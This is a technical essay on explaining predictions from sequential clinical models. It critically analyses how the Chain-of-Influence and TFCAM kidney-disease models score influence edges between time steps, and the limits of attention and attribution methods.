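# Tracing influence across time steps in sequential clinical models, for cohorts and for single patients

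## Patient records as sequences, and what explaining a prediction means

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as dying during the current hospital stay or eventually needing dialysis. Older models mostly work from a summary of the records, such as the latest value of each blood test and a count of past diagnoses. A sequential clinical model keeps the measurements in time order and predicts from the whole series, so it can pick up trends that a summary loses. Its predictions are also harder to explain, because a poor kidney reading in March may affect the prediction directly or only through what followed in June.

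### The record as a table

Such a series usually takes the form of a table with one row per time step and one column per feature. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) uses two very different datasets. The first covers 1,422 people with chronic kidney disease who came in every three months for two years. Each patient's table has eight time steps, t0 to t7, and 38 features, for a total of 304 cells. The features fall into four groups: demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, and the number and cost of insurance claims. The model uses this table to predict whether the patient will progress to end-stage renal disease, when survival depends on dialysis or a transplant. Eighty-six patients (6%) progressed to that stage.

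The second table comes from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of hospital records, and covers the first intensive-care stay of 65,366 patients. Each patient's record has 48 hourly time steps and 15 features (seven vital signs, six laboratory tests, age and sex), for a total of 720 cells. The outcome is death in hospital, which occurred in 10.8% of patients.

Most of those 720 cells started out empty. Hospitals don't draw blood every hour, so between 92% and 94% of the laboratory cells have no measurement. Even heart rate is missing in more than a quarter of the hours. Li and Padman fill the gaps with statistical estimates and add columns that show which values were measured and how long it has been since the last measurement. When an explanation gives a score to "potassium at hour 31", that score will therefore usually apply to an estimate.

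### How the models read a series

A recurrent network processes the rows one at a time. At each step, it computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the current row. By the last visit, the hidden state is a compressed summary of the record so far, and there is no simple way to tell how each visit affected it. The two common variants, LSTM and GRU, add gates that help the network retain older information as the hidden state is updated.

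A bidirectional network makes a second pass from the last row to the first and joins the two hidden states at every step. This is legitimate when the prediction comes after the whole window, since all eight visits are already in the past. But the joined state at the third visit also carries information from the eighth, so a weight on the third visit does not apply to that visit's measurements alone.

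Attention gives the model direct access to every step. In the simple version that Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, set out, the network computes a relevance score for each hidden state $h_t$ using learned parameters $W$, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{W\cdot h_t}}{\sum_i e^{W\cdot h_i}},\qquad c=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

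The prediction then depends on $c$, not just on the final hidden state. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ are popular partly because they look like an explanation and require no extra computation.

A transformer has no recurrence. Each time step attends to all time steps, including itself, so eight visits produce an 8-by-8 grid of attention weights. The model has several layers, and each layer computes several of these grids in parallel, one per "head". Because attention ignores order, the model adds a position code to each row. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) identifies recurrent models, attention-based models and hybrids of the two as the dominant families in clinical time-series prediction.

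### Scores for cells, and what a flat map leaves out

An attribution method divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. Each cell gets an attribution score, which is positive if the cell raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. Two methods appear often.

A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that cell's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the cells could be revealed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this idea from game theory under the name SHAP. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline to the patient's actual values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each cell along the way:

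$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x'+a(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

where $F$ is the model, $x$ the patient's values and $x'$ the baseline. Both sets of scores balance like accounts. Shapley values add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one, Integrated Gradients to the gap between this prediction and the baseline's.

Attribution methods can disagree even when their scores add up to the same change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input raises the output until the other is in place.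 Neither answer is a mistake. The disagreement can also be large on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method builds in assumptions, and that a score means little without them. For a patient, the choice of baseline is one such assumption, since using an average patient as the baseline would give different scores from using a healthy person.

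Colouring the 304 cells of a kidney patient's table by score produces a heat map of which measurements mattered and when. Even if everyone agrees on the scoring method, the map doesn't show connections between cells, so a reader cannot tell whether an early measurement influenced the prediction directly or through a later one.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, show how misleading this can be with a textbook example. A model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, the rain, the sprinkler and how wet the pavement is. The season affects slipperiness only through the other variables, so methods that treat the inputs as a flat list give it zero importance, even though changing the season would change the outcome. *Shapley Flow* instead gives credit to the arrows between variables. In a similar clinical example from Li and Padman, a drop in blood pressure leads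 staff to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, which then affects heart rate and organ function within hours. A flat map may highlight the later readings and give little weight to the original drop.

An edge links a feature at one time step to a feature at a later one, and an influence pathway is a chain of edges that ends in the prediction. A kidney patient with eight visits and 38 features per visit has 304 cells but 40,432 possible edges, because the visits form 28 earlier-later pairs and each pair allows 38 × 38 edges.

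Some apparent fixes still produce flat explanations. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* notes that Integrated Gradients takes no account of dependencies between time points, and combines it with a second method that scores time steps and features separately and multiplies the two scores. This may well show more precisely when something mattered, but the output is still one number for each feature at each time step.

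The phrase "acted through" can also mislead. Shapley Flow needs the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs affect which others. A sequential clinical model has no such diagram. Its input table is fixed before the calculation starts, so the March reading cannot change the June reading during it. But the network can mix information from the March row into its internal representation of June. An edge read off the model's internals describes that mixing and does not establish that anything similar happened in the patient.

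### RETAIN

Much of this work began with RETAIN (Reverse Time Attention), which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built to be about as accurate as a recurrent network while showing where each prediction came from. They designed it to imitate a doctor who starts from the present and works back through the patient's file.

RETAIN first converts each visit into a list of numbers, using a linear step that does not mix information between visits. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight per visit, $\alpha_j$, and these weights add up to 1. The other produces a list of feature weights per visit, $\beta_j$, each between −1 and 1, which can strengthen, mute or flip parts of the visit's representation. The model multiplies each visit's representation by both kinds of weight, sums over visits, and converts the total into a probability with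 a final linear step and a squashing function.

Since everything outside the two weight-making networks is linear, the sum comes apart again. The contribution of feature $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W\left(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right)x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the recorded value, $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the list of numbers the model has learned for that feature, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $W$ is the final linear step. The contributions plus one constant sum exactly to the model's score before the final squashing function.

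Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on heart failure, with 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls from the Sutter Health system. Its AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random control) was 0.871, about the same as an ordinary recurrent network's and well above the 0.790 of logistic regression on counts of codes. They then examined the prediction for one patient, who had a series of skin problems followed by a rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the recent heart codes contributed a great deal and the skin codes almost nothing. When the same visits were put in reverse order, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%, whereas a model that only counts codes would have predicted the same risk for both orders.

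The contribution formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although both depend on the record. Suppose a code at the sixth of seven visits contributed 0.8 to the score. Deleting it may not lower the score by 0.8, because the code also affected the weights of the sixth visit and every earlier one. The seventh visit's weight can change too, because the visit weights must add up to 1. Visits in RETAIN therefore affect one another through the networks that compute the weights, and the contribution formula does not capture these effects.

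In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how the model could identify interactions between variables when it calculated contributions for individual variables. The same reviewer objected that the records ran up to the date of diagnosis, which no one knows in advance. The last visits before a diagnosis probably include the work-up for it, so finding that the model gives them heavy weight is less informative than it seems. Other reviewers pointed out that the case for interpretability rested on a single patient, and that real visits do not come at even intervals.

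*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) simulated records in which a spike in one feature set the outcome, so that the important cells were known. On a measure of how well each method's scores picked out those cells, where 0.5 is chance, RETAIN scored 0.25 and every other method scored above 0.9. RETAIN's scores can only describe RETAIN, so part of the failure may lie in what the model learned rather than in how well the scores reflect it, but either way they would not show a user which cells set the outcome.

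Later work kept the two kinds of weight and added links between time steps. In *No Black Box Anymore*, Li, Yao and Padman (2025) added these links by attaching a transformer to a RETAIN-style design in their kidney model, TFCAM. Chain-of-Influence continues this line of work.

### Faithful, plausible, true

A nephrologist may find a traced pathway convincing when it runs from diabetes at the first visit through worsening kidney function to a high predicted risk. That judgment does not establish that the model works that way, or that the disease does.

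An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually uses, and plausible if it fits what the reader knows. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People have often claimed that attention is inherently interpretable, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept such claims about a design until they have been tested, a warning that applies to RETAIN and its descendants.

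*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares its model's SHAP scores with its attention weights. The two agreed on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, all sensible signs of sepsis. They partly disagreed on glucose, white-cell count, breathing rate and temperature, and attention weights were sometimes higher for vital signs simply because staff record them often. The researchers take the agreement as strengthening the interpretation, but it does so only slightly, because two methods can agree on a sensible list without either explaining the model well. A cleaner approach is to measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests faithfulness by disturbing the highlighted cells, and plausibility by comparing them with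 a standard scale of organ failure.

Causal truth concerns the patient's body and care, and the model may not capture it. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's effect as the average outcome if one could set the feature to one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome if one could set it to one standard deviation below. Setting a feature means changing it, rather than observing it at that value. The paper uses small simulated systems to show that SHAP importance can understate or overstate causal effect. An early cause that acts entirely through a later variable gets a low SHAP score, although changing it would change the outcome a great deal. A feature that is a consequence of the outcome gets a high score, although changing it would not affect the outcome. The kidney table may include features of this second kind, such as the cost of outpatient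 care. A model may rely heavily on that cost, and a faithful trace would then have to show it, even though nobody would expect lower bills to protect a kidney.

Changing how Shapley values are computed does not remove this limitation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the values can reflect either the model or the data. The second option respects correlations among the inputs and can credit a feature the model never uses, but correlations are still not causes. Li and Padman call their own chains statistical associations, not formal causal pathways.

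### One patient or many

The explanations discussed so far are patient-level. They explain a single prediction, which is what a clinician at the bedside needs. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, or a researcher looking for risk factors, wants a cohort-level explanation of how the model behaves over a whole group.

Explanations for a cohort are usually built from explanations for single patients. The intensive-care study *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* computed SHAP values for every patient on a ventilator in its test data. Averaging these values over patients gave a ranking of features for the whole group. Each patient's own values explained individual alarms, with heat maps showing how vital signs, ventilator settings and depth of sedation had added to the risk over time. A feature near the top of the group's ranking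 may have played no part in a given patient's alarm.

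## How two kidney-disease models compute a chain of influence

TFCAM (Temporal-Feature Cross Attention Mechanism) is meant to show the links that a ranking of features leaves out, whether the ranking covers one patient or a whole ward. Li and colleagues released it in March 2025 and presented it that November at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association. Its successor, Chain-of-Influence, came out in October 2025, and Li and Padman revised it in January 2026. Both models are trained on data from the same kidney patients, and both use the same short formula to score the link between two cells of a patient's table.

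### From a patient's table to a prediction

Chain-of-Influence first converts each visit's 38 values into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the 38 values, using learned weights that form a matrix $W_{emb}$. The embedding has 16 numbers in the version that performed best on the kidney data. The model then adds a position code to each embedding.

Two bidirectional LSTMs process these embeddings in parallel. One produces a visit weight $\alpha_t$, a single number for each visit. The other produces the feature weights $\beta_t$, one for each of the 16 embedding entries. The name "feature weights" is slightly misleading because each entry blends all 38 features, so no weight belongs to a single feature such as haemoglobin or diabetes.

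The two kinds of weight come from RETAIN, but here the visit weights don't have to add up to 1. Each $\alpha_t$ passes separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so a patient's eight weights could in principle all be high or all be low. The feature weights, which could be negative in RETAIN, also lie between 0 and 1 here, so they can shrink part of a visit's representation but not flip its sign.

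The model multiplies the embeddings by $\beta$ and passes them through a stack of transformer layers, eight in the best version, with two attention heads each. This is where the visits exchange information. Only afterwards does the model multiply each visit's representation by $\alpha_t$. It then averages over the visits and feeds the result to a small two-layer network, which produces the prediction:

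$$X \;\to\; E \;\xrightarrow{\;\times\,\beta\;}\; \text{transformer layers} \;\xrightarrow{\;\times\,\alpha\;}\; \text{average over visits} \;\to\; \text{prediction}$$

Chain-of-Influence applies $\alpha$ after the transformer, which changes what the weight means. In RETAIN, $\alpha_j$ multiplies only the embedding of visit $j$, whereas in Chain-of-Influence $\alpha$ multiplies the transformer's output at position $t$, which includes information from all eight visits. A high weight on the last visit therefore shows that the prediction draws heavily on the last position, but some of the information there may have come from the first visit.

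TFCAM has the same main parts, but Li and colleagues describe some of the model only in words. They feed the position-coded embeddings to the transformer but give no equation for how $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the transformer's output combine into a prediction.

Both models predict well. TFCAM reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kidney data, against 0.93 for both RETAIN and a plain LSTM. Chain-of-Influence reached 0.960. Because only 86 patients progressed, Li and Padman added artificial progressors to its training data, made by blending the records of real ones. Without any correction for the imbalance, its AUC was 0.930. An ordinary transformer with the same correction scored 0.955, and since each figure has a margin of about ±0.01, the difference between the two models is too small to mean much. The main reason to choose Chain-of-Influence over the ordinary transformer is therefore its explanations.

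### The contribution matrix

The explanation has two ingredients. The first is a contribution matrix $C$, with one entry for each cell of the patient's table:

$$C[t,i]=\alpha_t\sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,W_{emb}[k,i]\,x_{t,i}$$

For phosphorus at visit t6, for example, the calculation multiplies the patient's phosphorus value $x_{t,i}$ by the learned weight that maps phosphorus to each embedding entry. It then shrinks each product by multiplying it by the matching $\beta$. Finally, it sums the results and multiplies the total by the visit's $\alpha$.

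The formula for $C$ looks almost the same as the contribution formula Choi and colleagues give for RETAIN, but it omits the output weights, which determine how much each embedding entry raises or lowers the predicted risk. $C$ therefore adds up the embedding entries as if they all affected the risk in the same direction and with equal weight.

The sign of a feature's contribution in $C$ doesn't reliably show whether the feature raised or lowered the risk. Suppose an embedding has two entries, where the first raises the risk and the second lowers it. A feature that adds 1 to the first entry and subtracts 1 from the second raises the risk through both, but if the two $\beta$ weights are equal, its contribution in $C$ is exactly zero.

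$C$ is also proportional to the recorded value, so it depends on which value is set to 0. In the intensive-care data, Li and Padman rescale every continuous measurement so that its average becomes 0. A patient whose heart rate is exactly average then gets a heart-rate contribution of 0, even if the return to average was that day's most important improvement. The kidney table codes men as 0 and women as 1. If those codes enter the network unchanged, sex can contribute at all eight visits for a woman but at none for a man. Likewise, diabetes can appear in an explanation only for patients who have it.

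### The attention matrix

The second ingredient is a grid $A$ that links the visits. It comes from the transformer's attention weights, in the form introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer turns every visit's representation into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one visit with the keys of all the visits, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

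$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the visits, and $d_k$ is the length of a query. The softmax part is an 8-by-8 grid for each head in each layer. With eight layers and two heads there are 16 such grids, and both kidney models average them into one:

$$A[t,t']=\underset{l,\,h}{\text{mean}}\;A^{(l,h)}[t,t']$$

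where the mean runs over every layer $l$ and every head $h$. Since the weights for each visit still add up to 1 after averaging, a typical entry in a grid of eight visits is 0.125.

Averaging over heads is common, and PyTorch's transformer module *MultiheadAttention* returns head-averaged weights by default. But Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads so that the model could draw on different positions for different kinds of information. If one of two heads gives a visit a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0, the average is 0.2, the same as if both had given it 0.2. Li and Padman acknowledge that their averaging may hide the roles of individual components.

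Averaging over layers also hides which visit the information first came from. In the first layer, position t6 holds only the embedding of the visit at t6, although $\beta$ has already brought in some influence from other visits. By the eighth layer the position holds a mixture, so attention to it may pass on information that it picked up from t1 several layers earlier. The averaged grid counts this as a link from t6. Attention weights also leave out the size of the values they multiply, so a weight of 0.5 on a value near zero contributes almost nothing.

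### Nine edges

The score for an edge from feature $i$ at time $t$ to feature $j$ at a later time $t'$ multiplies the two contributions by the attention entry that links the two visits:

$$I(t,i;t',j)=A[t,t']\;C[t,i]\;C[t',j]$$

An invented patient with three features is enough to see how it behaves. The features are eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood), haemoglobin and phosphorus. Suppose that at t6 their contributions are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, that at t7 they are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, and that $A[t_6,t_7]$ is 0.2. The edge from eGFR at t6 to eGFR at t7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.060. All nine edges follow in the same way:

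| From t6 ↓ to t7 → | eGFR (0.5) | Haemoglobin (−0.4) | Phosphorus (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR (0.6) | 0.060 | −0.048 | 0.024 |
| Haemoglobin (−0.3) | −0.030 | 0.024 | −0.012 |
| Phosphorus (0.1) | 0.010 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

Several properties of these scores follow from the published equations by algebra alone. Li and Padman do not report these properties, but the table is enough to check most of them.

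### Every target has the same sources

Ignoring signs, the entries in the first column are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, as are those in the second and third. The columns share this ratio because $C[t,i]$ is the only part of the formula that depends on the source feature, and it is the same for every target. So for one patient, the sources at a given time step rank in the same order of size for every feature at every later visit.

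A nephrologist would expect an earlier feature's influence to depend on the target. Earlier kidney function should matter a good deal for later haemoglobin, and earlier hospital bills for later hospital bills. The formula cannot express this because $C$ describes single cells and $A$ describes pairs of visits, so no term is specific to a pair of features. A kidney patient's graph can have 40,432 edges, but 332 numbers (304 contributions and 28 attention entries) determine all of their scores.

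This considerably affects the pathways that Li and colleagues trace backward from a prediction. They pick the most important features at t7, find the strongest sources of those features at t6, and repeat for as many levels as the user wants. In the invented patient, eGFR at t6 is the strongest source of eGFR, haemoglobin and phosphorus at t7. With 38 features, every branch from t7 likewise leads back to the same few features at t6. The resulting picture has a hub through which everything seems to flow, and it would have one regardless of what the model had learned about how features relate.

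Signs can hide this. A user who looks for the largest positive source, rather than the largest in absolute value, will find eGFR for the first and third targets and haemoglobin for the second. Haemoglobin comes out largest only because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the result is not evidence of a specific link between earlier and later haemoglobin.

The strongest edge between two visits, ignoring sign, always joins the largest contribution at the first visit to the largest at the second. If the same feature is largest at both, the strongest edge runs from that feature to itself. The formula produces a strong edge of this kind for any feature whose contribution stays large, so the edge does not by itself show that a condition reinforces itself over time. Age is a good test because the kidney table records it at baseline, so its value is the same at every visit. If age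 contributes strongly at both t2 and t6, the formula gives a strong edge between the two, even though the second value is a copy of the first.

### What the sign of an edge means

Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of an edge depends only on the two contributions. A negative edge means only that they have opposite signs, and two negative contributions make a positive edge. In the table, the edges from haemoglobin to haemoglobin and from eGFR to phosphorus both score 0.024, although the first joins two negative contributions and the second joins two positive ones.

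Across a whole graph, each cell with a nonzero contribution therefore belongs to either a positive or a negative group. Edges within a group are positive and edges between groups are negative, so the signs of the edges from A to B and from B to C determine the sign of the edge from A to C. Real influences don't have to follow this rule. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure directly and raise it through a reflex.

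The signs have different meanings in the two papers, and neither meaning follows from the formula. Li and colleagues take a positive edge to mean that higher values of one feature predict higher values of the other. Supporting that would require comparing the two features across patients, which the formula doesn't do. Li and Padman colour some edges as "risk-enhancing" and others as protective. But even if a negative contribution did mean lower risk, haemoglobin would have lowered the invented patient's risk at both visits, and the edge between them would still be positive.

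### Late visits make strong edges

Each contribution includes the weight of its visit as a factor, so every edge includes the product $\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t'}$. Li and Padman report visit weights of about 0.08 for t1 to t3, rising to 0.29 at the last two visits. For a patient with those weights, the product is 0.0064 for an edge from t1 to t2 and 0.0841 for an edge from t6 to t7. Other things being equal, the later edge is about 13 times as strong.

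Even the highest possible attention entry would not rank the early edge above the late one. With an entry of 1 for the early pair of visits and a typical entry of 0.125 for the late pair, the early edge has a value of about 0.0064 and the late edge about 0.0105.

This may be partly right, since if a model relies on recent visits, its explanation should show that. But the score combines the importance of an edge's two ends with the strength of the connection between them. If a patient's twenty top-ranked edges fall between t5 and t7, the ranking mostly reflects the visit weights. To compare connections, it would make more sense to look at $A$ separately, or to compare edges only within one pair of visits.

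### Scores that do not add up

Unlike RETAIN's contributions, those in $C$ do not add up to the model's score. They use the embedding weights and the two kinds of attention weight, but leave out all the transformer layers and the final network, which come between the embedding and the prediction.

The skipped part contributes substantially to the model's predictive performance. When Li and Padman tested Chain-of-Influence without the transformer, its AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.885 on the kidney data and from 0.950 to 0.870 on the intensive-care data. The attention matrix recovers how strongly the transformer's positions draw on one another, but not what they pass on or what the layers do with it afterwards.

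Multiplying by $A$ doesn't restore a total either. The nine edges in the table add up to 0.024, which is the attention entry times the sum of the contributions at each visit (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3). That figure has no fixed relation to the predicted risk, and an edge of 0.060 does not mean six percentage points. Because each edge is a product of two contributions, doubling every contribution makes every edge four times as large.

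The formula scores one edge at a time. Multiplying the scores along a longer chain, such as t5 to t6 to t7, would count the contribution at t6 twice, once as the end of the first edge and once as the start of the second. This would inflate the chain's score when the middle feature is prominent.

Li and Padman describe their output as an audit trail that shows how a feature contributes directly and through other variables. An auditor would want the direct and indirect parts to add up to a total, but these scores have no total and do not divide the prediction among pathways. They can still help a user find cells that carry large weights at connected visits, and the user could then test whether changing those cells changes the prediction.

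### Which way the arrow points

An edge from t6 to t7 should depend on how much the model's representation of t7 uses t6. Whether $A[t_6,t_7]$ measures this depends on the order of the indices, which the two papers describe differently.

The row is usually the position that reads from others, and the column is the position it reads from. PyTorch returns its attention weights in this layout, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also treats row $A_t$ as probabilities for the positions that $t$ reads from. Under this convention, $A[t_6,t_7]$ measures how much $t_6$ reads from $t_7$, so the information runs from the later visit to the earlier one. The correct weight for the edge is $A[t_7,t_6]$.

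Li and colleagues define $A[t,t']$ as the extent to which information from $t$ enters the representation of a later $t'$. This gives the edge the right direction but reverses the usual order of the indices, which puts the receiving time step first. Li and Padman describe the same symbol as the attention "from time step t' to time step t", and higher values as stronger dependencies from $t'$ to $t$. Read as a flow of information, their description follows the usual index order but sends information from the later visit to the earlier one, opposite to the edge. It could also mean that $t'$ attends to $t$, in which case the two papers agree. Both papers use the same formula for the edge.

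The equations alone don't show whether the edges point the right way, but someone with the code and a trained model could quickly check. If each row of the averaged grid adds up to 1, the rows are the positions that draw on others, and the formula uses the wrong entry. If each column adds up to 1, someone has already swapped the indices, and the edges point the right way.

Some transformers avoid part of this problem with a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. Vaswani and colleagues use one in the half of their model that generates text, where a word must not depend on words that come after it, but not in the half that reads the input. Neither kidney paper describes a mask, and PyTorch does not apply one by default. With a mask and the usual order of indices, $A[t,t']$ would be zero whenever $t$ is earlier than $t'$, and the graph would have no edges. The papers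 show edges, so either the models have no mask or the indices are swapped.

Suppose that $A[t_6,t_7]$ is 0.2, as in the invented patient, and $A[t_7,t_6]$ is 0.05. Mistakenly using the second number would shrink all nine edges to a quarter of their size but keep them in the same order. It would also change how they compare with edges between other visits, and therefore which edges appear in a picture of the patient's strongest links.

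Apart from $A$, the score has no direction, because the product $C[t,i]\times C[t',j]$ is the same whichever cell comes first. The arrows point forward in time because the formula considers only pairs in which $t$ is earlier than $t'$.

The direction of influence becomes less clear again inside the contributions, because the LSTMs are bidirectional and the weights for t1 depend partly on t7. If a patient's eGFR collapses at t7, more than a year after t2, the backward LSTM can carry this to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at t1 and t2. This changes the contributions at both visits, and therefore the strength of the edge from t1 to t2. The same can happen in RETAIN, which reads the visits backward.

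This does not harm the prediction, but it limits what a clinician can infer from the trace. The edge from t1 to t2 describes how the model treats those visits in hindsight. The same edge would probably have had a different score if someone had run the model after the third visit, so clinicians should not read the trace as a history of what the model would have flagged at the time.

Li and Padman caution that their chains are only statistical associations, whereas the earlier paper refers to potential causal pathways in the progression of the disease. A single edge does not necessarily reflect even an association, because two features that are unrelated across patients can still share a strong edge in one patient if both have large contributions and the attention entry between the two visits is high.

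### How many scores there are

The number of scores grows with the square of both the number of time steps and the number of features, which Li and Padman write as $O(T^2\cdot F^2)$. A kidney patient has 40,432 scores (28 pairs of visits times 1,444 pairs of features), and the whole cohort has about 57 million.

The problem is worse for hospital data, where 48 hourly time steps give 1,128 pairs of hours. Each pair of hours needs 225 scores, one for each pairing of the 15 clinical features. That makes 253,800 scores per patient and more than 16 billion for all 65,366 patients. Adding edges for the extra columns that record missing values would increase these totals. Extending the record from two days to a week would raise the number of scores per patient to about 3.2 million.

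These large numbers come from listing the edges after training. Training itself takes much less computation. On two consumer graphics cards, one training run of Chain-of-Influence took about 24 minutes on the kidney data and 78 minutes on the intensive-care data, compared with 9 and 24 minutes for RETAIN. Li and Padman compute all the edges at once with a single vectorised operation, but they list the computation required as a limitation for very long records or very many features. They suggest that sparse approximations might help.

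Much of this computation looks avoidable. Because the contributions and attention entries determine every score, a program can store those and compute each edge only on request. To find the strongest edge between two visits, it needs only the largest contribution at each visit, so it checks 76 numbers instead of 1,444. This shortcut works for the same reason the scores contain so little information about particular pairs of features.

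A clinician can look at a few dozen edges at most. For one kidney patient, a graph with 40 edges shows about one in a thousand of the edges the model provides, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

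## The kidney models read for a cohort and for one patient

A reader can take in only a few dozen of the 40,432 edges, and can pick them for a whole cohort or for one patient. Li and colleagues show a graph for all the kidney patients together, and Li and Padman show graphs for single patients. Quirks in the patients' records affect both kinds of graph.

### The kidney patients

Li and Padman (2025), in *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, built the dataset from insurance claims and clinical records for 2009 to 2018. They started with 10,326 patients. The final 1,422 had complete claims and clinical data for 24 months after a diagnosis of stage 3 (of 5) kidney disease.

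A "visit" in this dataset is a three-month bin. It combines all the claims and test results from those months, so a patient may have seen a doctor five times in one bin and not at all in the next. The bins run from t0 (months 0 to 3) to t7 (months 21 to 24).

The dataset excludes anyone who reached end-stage disease during the 24 months. The 86 progressors reached it later, on average 4.8 years after their stage 3 diagnosis, so their records typically stop almost three years before kidney failure. The other 1,336 had not progressed when the data ended in 2018, but some may have since. Li and Padman suspect that these later progressions account for some of their model's false alarms.

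Stage 5, a yes-or-no entry for an eGFR below 15, features heavily in the traces. At some point in the 24 months, 42 progressors and 277 other patients had this entry. About 13% of patients with it went on to end-stage disease, against 4% of those without it. It is a strong warning sign, but more than half of the progressors never had it in the window.

Claims data includes diagnosis codes as well as costs. An LSTM that Li and Padman trained on claims alone reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for clinical data alone and 0.93 for the two together. A faithful trace of a model trained with claims data will therefore probably include some billing features, whether or not a nephrologist finds them meaningful.

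### How much the results can support

On the kidney data, TFCAM's AUC is 0.02 higher than its baselines', and Chain-of-Influence's is 0.005 higher than an ordinary transformer's. These small differences are based on very few progressors. Li and Padman hold out 20% of patients for testing, which is about 284 people, of whom about 17 would have progressed. Chain-of-Influence identifies 66% of progressors and the transformer 64%, which is a difference of about a third of a patient out of 17, averaged over five training runs.

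The published margins of about ±0.01 cover the variation between those five runs, but not the chance involved in which patients ended up in the test set. The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives roughly ±0.07 for a test set of this size, so the kidney data can't reliably rank the better models.

Accuracy is even less informative here, because a model that always predicted no progression would be right 94% of the time. TFCAM's accuracy is also 94%, and Chain-of-Influence's is 95%. The 95% seems inconsistent with the other figures in the same table. If 6% of patients progress, a model that finds 66% of them and is right in 82% of its alarms should have an accuracy of about 97%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the proportion of patients who progressed was different in the test set.

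The comparison on intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV is firmer because the test set has about 13,000 people, of whom some 1,400 died. Chain-of-Influence reached an AUC of 0.950, against 0.944 for RETAIN and 0.920 for StageNet, a recurrent model that represents disease as a series of stages. Li and Padman emphasize the difference in alarms more. RETAIN flagged every patient who died, but half of its alarms were false, while Chain-of-Influence flagged 88% of those who died and 15% of its alarms were false. Because the two models' AUCs are so close, much of that difference may come from where each model's alarm threshold was set.

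The two datasets also differ in which weights matter more to the model's performance. Removing the visit weights lowered the AUC by 0.090 on the intensive-care data and 0.050 on the kidney data. Removing the feature weights lowered it by 0.055 and 0.065, respectively. Li and Padman conclude that timing matters more in intensive care, and that in kidney disease it matters more which measurements get worse.

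### The cohort trace

For their cohort graph, Li and colleagues start from the prediction for all patients and trace back three levels, from t7 to t5. The most important features at t7 include stage 4, stage 5 and eGFR. A user could also start the trace from any feature at any time step.

The paper singles out these edges:

- Stage 5 at t5 has a strong positive edge to stage 5 at t6, which in turn has a strong edge to stage 5 at t7.
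- Consecutive eGFR values have strong edges between them.
- Stage 5 at t5 has a strong negative edge to heart failure at t6.
- The cost of inpatient care at t5 has edges to several features at t6.

The chain through stage 5 looks like the main route to kidney failure for the cohort, but few of the patients can be on it. In an error analysis of their earlier LSTM, Li and Padman reported a stage 5 entry at t6 for 36% of the 70 progressors the model had identified and 6% of the 16 it had missed. Among patients who did not progress, 9% of the 1,319 the model had classified correctly and 35% of the 17 false alarms had such an entry. In total, that is about 150 of the 1,422 patients, or 11%.

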